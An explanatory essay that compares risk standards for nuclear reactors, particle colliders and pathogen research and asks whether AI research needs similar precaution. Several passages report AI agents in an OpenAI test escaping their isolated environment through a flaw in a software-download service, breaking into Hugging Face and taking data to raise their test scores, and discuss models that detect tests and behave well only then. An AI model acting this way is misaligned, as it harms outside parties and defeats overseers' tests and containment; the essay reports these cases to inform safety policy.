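Engineers design reactors with defence in depth, meaning that several layers of protection must fail before anyone outside is harmed. The solid fuel traps most of the radioactive material. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel encloses the tubes, and in most designs a concrete containment building encloses the vessel. Emergency pumps and generators protect these barriers, and evacuation plans protect the public if the barriers fail. Engineers expect any one layer to fail occasionally, but defence in depth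 works well only if the layers do not all fail for the same reason.

### A fault tree in numbers

Regulators and operators use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often all the layers might fail. Because serious accidents are too rare to count, analysts break them into chains of smaller failures, such as a pump not starting, and combine the probabilities of those failures. They often use a fault tree to show how the failures combine, with the accident at the top and its possible causes branching out below.

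Suppose a reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel. If the power lines fail, two diesel generators should start, and either one is enough. If neither starts, the crew has a few hours to restore cooling by other means. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Event | What it requires | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines fail | – | 0.1 per year |
| Generator 1 fails | – | 0.01 |
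| Generator 2 fails | – | 0.01 |
| One cause, such as a flood, disables both generators | – | 0.001 |
| No emergency power | Both generators fail separately, or one cause disables both | 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011 |
| Crew does not restore cooling in time | – | 0.1 |
| Core damage | Power lines fail, there is no emergency power and the crew does not restore cooling | 0.1 × 0.0011 × 0.1 = 0.000011 per year |

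The reactor would therefore suffer core damage, meaning that its fuel overheats and is badly damaged, about once in 90,000 years. An analyst who forgot the flood would have estimated once in a million years, which is eleven times too optimistic. Adding a third generator would not help much, because the same flood could disable it too.

At Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators. A fault tree covers only the causes that its analysts thought of, and the hardest causes to foresee are often those that disable several safeguards at once. The same problem affects Fouchier's estimate for his influenza laboratory, because the estimate assumes that many safeguards work independently.

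### The American safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two numerical goals for the added risk that a nuclear power plant may pose to people living nearby.

- **Prompt death.** For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
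- **Cancer death.** For the population within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of cancer death from all other causes.

About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year when the NRC set the goals, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore allow a plant to add a yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million of prompt death and 2 in a million of cancer death. Some papers about AI misstate the cancer goal as a 0.1% chance that a plant will raise people's cancer risk. That rule would be far weaker, since it would not limit how many cancers the plant might cause.

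Such small risks are hard to check directly, so the NRC also uses subsidiary goals for the reactor itself. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million. To meet the second goal, a plant that only just met the first would have to prevent a large release in at least 99 of every 100 core damage accidents. Behrens and Özcan describe these figures as requirements that American operators must meet, but the NRC uses them mainly to judge whether its own rules are strict enough, and it never settled on a definition of a large release. For core damage, Behrens and Özcan give a French limit of once in 100,000 reactor-years, which is ten times stricter.

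The goals leave out some serious harms. They concern deaths among people who live near a plant. The Fukushima accident killed few people, if any, through radiation, but it forced more than 150,000 from their homes. A plant could meet both health goals and still risk making a region uninhabitable.

### Predicted and observed accidents

Norman Rasmussen led the first full risk assessment of American reactors for the NRC, published in 1975. His team estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Four years later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the containment building. American power reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years by then, so Rasmussen's estimate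 implied just a few per cent chance of such an accident in that time.

Power reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, melted the cores of five reactors. That is one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one major accident per 7,000 reactor-years or so. In modern assessments of individual plants, the predicted rate of core damage is typically one per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years.

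Three accidents are too few to show that the world's reactors have missed the American goal. If the true rate were one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least three accidents by now would be about one in three. If it were one in 100,000, the chance would be about one in 900, so the more optimistic predictions were almost certainly wrong for the world's reactors as a whole. They may be right for the best plants today. The United States would not have licensed Chernobyl's design, and many operators strengthened their defences after each accident.

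### The collider reviews

Particle physicists cannot make even this rough comparison, because the disasters they have had to consider would leave nobody to count them. In 1999, a year before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, press reports suggested that it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to investigate three possibilities:

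- The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.
- They might produce a "strangelet", a clump of an unfamiliar form of matter that converted ordinary matter into more of itself.
- They might trigger a change in empty space itself, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The committee's main reassurance came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space. They have struck the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying it. But debris from these collisions moves fast, whereas beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave slow debris, which has more time to react with its surroundings.

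Dar, De Rújula and colleagues avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any dangerous strangelets made in these collisions would end up inside stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, the team calculated that the chance of RHIC causing a disaster was less than 2 in a billion per year. The Brookhaven committee's upper limits on the risk ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions, although it thought that theory alone excluded the danger.

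Nobody had decided beforehand how low the risk had to be. According to AI Impacts, the committee first called its result "a comfortable margin of error", then removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that a yearly risk of 2 in a billion would mean an average of 120 deaths over ten years, and that nobody would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year, and wanted such limits set well in advance with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment. His figure of 120 deaths is a maximum, because the calculation showed only that the yearly risk was no higher than 2 in a billion. But he was right that physicists had to choose a limit before they could judge whether the margin was comfortable.

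RHIC had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the cosmic ray argument. If cosmic ray collisions did destroy planets, observers would exist only on planets that had survived, so our own survival is poor evidence that the collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the age of the Earth, because if planets were often destroyed, observers would most likely live on one that had formed early in the universe's history. They put the corrected risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

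### When the safety argument may be wrong

The episode ended with a lower estimate of the risk, but it showed that experts could approve an experiment on the strength of a faulty argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, draw a general lesson. When a safety report gives a probability of disaster, that figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is then:

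P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster:

- Sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 1 in a billion
- Flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million

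The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the report's own estimate further would barely change the total. The same possibility of error would hardly affect an estimate of a more ordinary risk, such as a 10% chance of an accident.

Arguments can fail in their theory, their model or their calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. At the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, American designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out reactions of one form of lithium in the fuel. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial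 units and another processed them as metric. Castle Bravo is relevant to LA-602 because a bounding calculation protects against errors in the reactions it includes, but not against a reaction that was overlooked.

To show how often such arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were closely scrutinized. The 1999 strangelet analysis took about 30 steps, they add, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of containing an error, far more than the 2 in a billion risk it was meant to establish. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error in the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine that CERN built near Geneva. The 1 in 10 figure is based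 on statistical errors in medical and scientific papers, which were mostly slips in rounding and copying. Many errors of that kind would not affect a safety report's conclusion.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the argument was flawed and disaster followed would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as settling the question.

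Their conclusion depends heavily on this number. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If a physicist thought a collider had only a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth even without the safety report, the total in the earlier example would be about two in a billion instead of one in a million. Nobody can measure which initial estimate is right. The formula is most useful for showing that an estimate of one in a billion deserves little trust by itself, whatever the true risk is.

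Ord and colleagues answer several other objections. Uncertainty about an argument could lower a risk as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. The formula also doesn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, because nobody knows of any way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

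The most practical remedy is to find several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. Giddings and Mangano did this for the LHC in 2008. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, stable black holes should still keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays without being harmed. If they somehow lost their charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure. They also recommended dividing reviewers into a team that assesses the risk and a "red" team that tries to show the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

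No outside regulator had the job of deciding whether either collider might destroy the Earth. Opponents of the LHC asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in September 2008, after CERN had sent the first beams around the machine, and did not rule on the physics.

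## Should AI research meet the same standard?

People who want AI research to be as cautious as work on dangerous viruses or nuclear reactors generally rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The worst credible harm from general-purpose AI is on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear disaster.
2. Research whose worst harms are comparable deserves comparable caution.
3. When nobody knows how likely the harm is, that ignorance calls for more caution, not less.

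If all three are true, AI research needs a precautionary standard about as strict as those for biology and nuclear engineering, though the specific rules can differ. Air locks can't contain software, for example, but a developer could still be required to show that a test environment is sealed before running a dangerous model in it.

### How bad the worst case is

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability or explanation of how extinction might happen. The signatures are evidence that many informed people found the threat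 credible, which is all the premise requires, but they would not persuade a sceptic.

In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Javorsky cites a survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. The organisers asked specialists in language processing whether such a catastrophe was plausible this century, so those who agreed did not necessarily expect one.

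Some experts have since given much higher estimates than "plausible" suggests. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Paul Christiano helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the AI agents did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to seize control. Those are large exceptions, since the agents were trying to get a better test score.

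### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to change society as profoundly as electricity did, but gradually, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. Of the dangers they discuss, they consider the most speculative by far to be catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and causes a disaster.

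A speculative risk here means one that may actually be zero, where further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its orbit already determined whether it would hit, and more measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because no measurement today can reveal what governments will decide.

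Narayanan and Kapoor also think that ordinary testing would expose a misaligned system early. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would put that robot in charge of anything important. They regard deception, where a system behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, as an engineering problem, and they note that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it.

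Calling a risk speculative in this sense is a weak reason to ignore it. The danger from mirror life is speculative too, and so was the danger of igniting the atmosphere, since the laws of physics had already determined whether air would burn. Scientists still thought both dangers worth investigating before anyone went ahead. Astronomers also took the 2% seriously and kept observing the asteroid until they had an answer.

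The argument about testing assumes that an AI system has only the access that people decide to give it. The agents at OpenAI were supposed to be in an isolated environment. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* reports that the agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test, broke into its systems and took information that improved their scores. The test revealed this behaviour only after the agents had harmed another company.

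In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A year later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in. They also think the break-in supports their belief that dangerous behaviour will become obvious while AI systems are still far from causing serious harm.

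Whether that belief remains true depends partly on how quickly AI's abilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. The journalist Derek Thompson makes this point against comparisons with older technologies, writing that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses."

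No AI incident has come close to the damage of Chernobyl or a pandemic, so the argument that AI could cause harm on that scale relies on forecasts of what more capable systems will do. That makes the threat uncertain, but an uncertain threat can still be credible, and the premise requires only a credible worst case.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mostly on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents, rather than on restricting who can build or use AI. In their example, a criminal asks an AI model for a persuasive email. The model cannot distinguish requests for marketing emails from requests for fraudulent ones, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop the criminal. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training protect against fraudulent emails no matter who or what wrote them. Similarly, companies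 that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had help from AI.

They add that restricting access would be very hard. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was feasible because a bomb needs enriched uranium. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and rivals can match the leading models within months. If most people came to depend on a few permitted models, a single flaw could affect them all.

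They admit that some of their proposals could backfire. Encouraging companies to release open models, which anyone can download and modify, would spread power more widely but make a dangerous superintelligence harder to control. Other proposals, such as better warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, should help whatever AI turns out to be.

Resilience works best against harms from which a society can recover. A hospital network that loses its records to a cyberattack can restore them and improve its defences, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Resilience also doesn't replace care inside a laboratory. Countries prepare hospitals for epidemics but still require secure laboratories for Ebola virus, because preventing an outbreak is better than treating one.

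Much of the argument against restriction therefore does not apply to research. A rule that developers must isolate untested models does not limit who may build or use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor now want AI companies to invest more in controlling their agents and to adopt standards for running their organisations safely, which is close to what supporters of a precautionary standard ask for.

### When every option is dangerous

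Anyone who argues that comparable harms deserve comparable caution has to account for the harm that caution itself can do. Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a government delays a new medicine because it may injure patients, other patients may die for lack of it. A principle that prohibits anything that might cause serious harm would prohibit both approving the medicine and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on the dangers of the new thing and take the dangers of going without it for granted.

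Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees the same difficulty in AI research. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks not developing AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, but "building it too fast is reckless."

Restrictions can also have political drawbacks. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more it rests on anticipated harm, falls on people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal government procedures. Rules for a developer's own experiments meet this standard more easily than rules against misuse, because a company is directly responsible if its agents break into someone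 else's computers.

Sunstein's objection does not defeat a comparison between the harm that a precaution prevents and the benefit that it gives up.

### A test for waiting a year

Suppose a laboratory could train a powerful model now or spend a year on safety first. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if it goes ahead now, q the probability if it waits, L the loss in a catastrophe and B the benefit that people forgo during the year. On average, going ahead costs pL. Waiting costs qL + B. The laboratory should therefore wait if

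(p − q)L > B

If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as losing a year's benefits (L = 1,000B), waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

| Risk now (p) | Risk after waiting (q) | Reduction | Is the wait worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.95% | 0.05 points | No |
| 20% | 19% | 1 point | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2 points | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | None | No |

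Whether a delay is justified depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A year's delay gains nothing if nobody makes the model safer in that time, however dangerous the model is. The size of the risk, p, only limits how large the reduction can be. If p is already below 0.1%, no delay can reduce it by enough.

By the same reasoning, people can accept a serious risk and still favour waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, given how much it stands to gain. But even if the gamble is worth taking today, it may be better to wait if the odds will be better next year.

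A short delay needs a much smaller reduction in risk to justify it than a long one does. If a laboratory delays a model by two weeks to secure its test environment, it gives up about one twenty-sixth of a year's benefit, so the precaution has to cut the risk by only about 0.004 points. Delaying one company's model also gives up less benefit than delaying the whole field, because people can use its rivals' models in the meantime.

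### What delay would cost

The ratio of 1,000 is only an illustration, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives reasons to think it is too high. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares advanced AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

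His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of death would be about 0.07%, and people would live for another 1,400 years or so. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

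(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumed gain, and it falls to 33% if people would live only 60 more years instead of 1,400. Neither figure helps decide whether to wait a year, because both come from a comparison between launching now and never launching.

The waiting test can use Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would end all these deaths immediately, and only people alive today count, a catastrophe would be about 130 times as bad as a year's delay. To be worthwhile, a year's wait would then have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points.

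How long to wait then depends on how quickly safety work succeeds. Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and that each year of work removes a fixed share of what remains:

- **1% a year.** The first year removes only 0.2 points, so it is better not to wait.
- **10% a year.** The first year removes 2 points and the tenth still removes almost 0.8, so the best delay is ten years.
- **50% a year.** The risk falls to 1.25% in four years, after which another year would remove less than 0.75 points.

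Bostrom's more detailed models show the same pattern, with the longest delays at moderate to slow rates of progress. The delays are mostly under ten years, and often zero when the initial risk is low. They are longer if people care less about the distant future, because the extra centuries of life are worth less to them.

These results also depend on whose lives count. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left out the perspective of people who mainly want to prevent human extinction, along with other factors needed for an overall judgement. If future generations count, L becomes vastly larger and even a tiny reduction in risk can justify a year's wait. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best on that view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the new paper as an argument for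 accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient decides for himself, while a few companies would be deciding for eight billion people with different interests. An 80-year-old may die during a ten-year delay, but a ten-year-old would still have decades to benefit from a safer system.

Bostrom often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That would mean hurrying through research, and it makes sense only if a finished system is safe to keep in the laboratory while its makers study it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during this stage, before full deployment.

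### Pathogens, reactors and AI

Two kinds of research that could do equal harm may still differ in how well people understand the danger, whether they can contain it, and how much good the research does.

| | Dangerous pathogens | Nuclear reactors | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the mechanism of harm known?** | Largely, for natural diseases; less so for engineered ones | Yes. Fuel overheats and releases radioactive material | Disputed. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities |
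| **Can walls contain it?** | Yes, with sealed rooms and filtered air, though accidents happen | Yes, with steel and concrete, though they can fail | Only partly. Developers can isolate or switch off computers, but a connected system may find a way out |
| **How easily can people copy it?** | Skilled staff can grow a sample or sometimes rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence | A new reactor takes years to build | Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, but needs suitable computers to run them |
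| **How many organisations are involved?** | Many laboratories, but only a few dozen at the highest level of containment | About 440 power reactors, run by licensed operators | A few companies lead, and others follow within months |
| **How broad are the benefits?** | Mainly medicine and agriculture | Mainly electricity, with some medical uses | Potentially most kinds of work |
| **Can the hazard act on its own?** | It spreads and evolves, but cannot plan | No | It can pursue a goal over many steps and look for ways around obstacles |

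AI seems harder to contain than a reactor, easier to copy than a virus and better able than either to exploit a gap in its containment. These are reasons for developers to be at least as cautious about the conditions in which they run experiments. The breadth of AI's benefits favours less caution, because it makes every delay more harmful. Having many competing developers makes any rule harder to enforce, but that doesn't justify less care by those who can be made to follow one.

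Uncertainty about how AI might cause a disaster affects what kind of rule is needed more than how strict it should be. A biosafety committee can look up how a virus spreads and choose the right filters and suits. Nobody can yet choose precautions this way for a model whose abilities are unknown, so a standard for AI has to rely more on testing during development and on stopping when a test gives a worrying result.

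### What the analogies can do

Despite these differences, many researchers have looked to nuclear history for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. They note that AI is software, that private companies dominate its development, that inspectors would find it hard to monitor, and that no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Releasing a trained model also has no close nuclear equivalent, because it lets others use the model without the factories, materials or chips needed to make it.

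Sophia Hatz, a political scientist, finds that the comparison can still help in three ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be alike:

- **It provides concepts.** Strategists have adapted the theory of nuclear deterrence to ask whether countries might hold back from dangerous AI projects if rivals could sabotage them.
- **It warns of failures.** In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead and rejected it. A treaty that fixed one country's lead in AI could fail for the same reason.
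- **It widens the range of options.** Governments once seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly of dangerous nuclear work, so similar proposals for AI are not absurd.

One of the warnings applies to Bostrom's plan for a pause at the end. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and, according to Hatz's summary, concluded that even wartime secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind, so a developer that left safety work until the last moment would have little time to do it.

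Hatz selected works that were already using the analogy to make recommendations, so her review cannot show how many scholars find it useful. It does show that people can learn from an analogy even where copying the policy would fail. Several of the works conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would struggle to monitor software, and that inspectors might do better to track advanced chips.

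Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, prefers biology as a model. In her telling, the public first encountered nuclear technology as a weapon, then saw the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and turned against a power source that was far safer than oil. Rival superpowers agreed to ban biological weapons during the Cold War, and scientists and regulators set strict standards for biological research. The field still produced advances in energy and agriculture and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, a new type of vaccine at unprecedented speed. She concludes that early regulation protects an industry from the backlash that follows a disaster.

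Biology's record is more mixed than Javorsky suggests. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to discover. American rules for dangerous biological research still depend largely on federal funding, and copying that approach would leave a serious gap in AI, where private companies lead. Javorsky's point about backlash is stronger. It partly answers the worry about slowing progress, since a disaster could delay AI's benefits by more years than the precautions that would have prevented it.

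Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, argued in 2023 for regulating AI more like reactors. She thinks AI companies that compare AI's dangers to nuclear ones should accept the same kind of scrutiny that reactor operators face. Such scrutiny would be harder to apply to AI because AI developers mostly cannot specify what each part of a system must do and how it might fail, as reactor engineers can.

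Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI accidents to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, but to make a different point. Countries never raced to build unsafe power plants, they argue, because accidents mostly hurt the country that has them. That reasoning holds for a faulty medical device or a self-driving car, but it is less convincing for an AI agent on the internet, which can attack a company on another continent as easily as one nearby.

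Calling AI a normal technology does not settle how strictly to regulate it, because some normal technologies are very strictly regulated. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology, such as atomic energy or recombinant DNA. He therefore argues that AI needs safeguards, but he opposes a ban because he thinks it would drive the research underground, where nobody would monitor it.

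### When ignorance is a reason to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the idea that people should be more careful when they do not know the odds. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. But we know just as little about the effects of restrictions, which might increase the danger by concentrating AI in a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

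They are right that ignorance by itself favours neither side. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%. Someone who has to decide today, and will never learn which, should treat it like a known risk of 10%. The two cases differ once waiting can provide information. Suppose again that L = 1,000B:

- **A known risk of 10%.** If a year's wait would not make the system safer, it costs B and saves nothing.
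- **A risk of either 0% or 20%.** A year of tests will show which. If the system is safe, the laboratory goes ahead. If it is dangerous, the laboratory spends ten more years fixing it, at a cost of 10B. The average cost is B + ½ × 10B = 6B, whereas going ahead immediately costs 10% × 1,000B = 100B on average.

Even if the tests missed the danger half the time, the average cost would be 53.5B, still much less than 100B. But the tests have to be informative, and a model that detects a test and behaves well until it ends could make them worthless.

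Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between kinds of uncertainty supports caution in AI research. They call misalignment speculative because research could reveal whether the risk is real, and in that situation it makes sense to investigate before going ahead. They recommend gathering evidence as a policy goal in its own right. Some of that evidence can come only from training and testing more capable models, so simply halting research would leave the uncertainty unresolved. Containing the experiments, as biologists did after Asilomar, lets researchers learn while limiting the damage if they are wrong.

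Even a small chance that the danger is real can justify waiting. A regulator might be 95% sure that the risk of a takeover is zero, but give a 5% chance that Christiano is right and it is about 50%. Her overall estimate would be 2.5%. If a year of safety work would halve that risk, the reduction of 1.25 percentage points would pass the waiting test even with the stricter threshold of 0.75 points. If the work would remove only a tenth of the risk, the reduction of 0.25 points would pass with L = 1,000B but fail the stricter threshold.

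Both sides can also raise the objection about freedom. A company can reasonably complain that a rule based on disputed forecasts limits its research, but people outside can also reasonably complain that the company exposes them to a danger they never accepted, as Hugging Face could after OpenAI's test.

The most serious remaining problem is that a precaution might make things worse. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, q could be higher than p, and the pause would fail the test however large the possible loss. Supporters of a precaution therefore have to show how it would affect the risk, which is much easier for some measures than for others. It is hard to see how securing a test environment could make a catastrophe more likely, but a halt in one country might do so if the work moved to places with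 weaker rules.

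## Who must prove safety, and how low the risk must be

Someone has to supply evidence about the risk before anyone can compare a precaution's drawbacks with the harm it prevents. A rule could allow AI research unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or prohibit it unless the developer shows that it is safe.

The two rules differ only when the evidence is unclear. For example, a company might give a new model 1,000 tasks in a simulated internet and find that it never attacks another computer. The first rule allows the company to carry on because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, but the second requires it to explain what the results prove. They prove fairly little, because the true rate of attack could still be as high as 0.3%, calculated by dividing three by the number of trials, as for laboratory infections. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need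 300,000 tasks without an attack. Even that would prove little if the model could distinguish the simulation from the real internet.

The first rule also gives a company a reason not to test, because a company that runs no tests finds no danger. The second makes the company bear the consequences of not knowing whether its model is safe. The company is usually the only organisation that can find out, because outsiders can't test a model they have no access to.

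The second rule blocks some harmless research. A university group that adjusts a small model could not afford 300,000 tests, and nobody would be safer if it ran them. A strict burden of proof therefore makes sense only for systems that could plausibly do great harm.

### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) applies the second rule to highly capable AI systems that could endanger society as a whole. Affirmative safety means that before going ahead, a developer must show regulators that its activities keep certain risks below set limits. The regulators choose the risks and the limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 each for AI systems escaping human control and for biological weapons made with AI's help, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

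A real regulator would have to make these limits more precise. They don't specify a time period, and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year is very different from the same chance over a company's lifetime. A developer could also stay within all eight suggested limits and still have up to a 1 in 450 chance of causing at least one of the harms. Most of that chance comes from the limits for concentrated power and economic shock, which are a hundred times looser than the limit for loss of control.

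A record without accidents is weak evidence of safety under this approach. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and managers thought the damage was tolerable because those flights had returned safely. Feynman saw it as a sign that the rockets were not working as designed and that nobody knew how much worse the damage could get. An AI developer whose model did something unexpected in training would have to explain it, even if no harm followed.

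Wasil and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that a developer could present. Much of it comes from a finished model, which does not exist before training starts. Under a rule about training, the developer would have to rely on earlier models and on its own preparations.

| Evidence | What it concerns | What a developer could offer before a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | How a model acts across many situations, including attempts to provoke it | Results from the previous model and from small versions of the new one |
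| Cognitive | What happens inside a model when it produces an answer | Proof that the developer's tools can detect deception in other models |
| Developmental | Whether the training method guarantees safe behaviour | Mathematical proofs about the method, if any exist |
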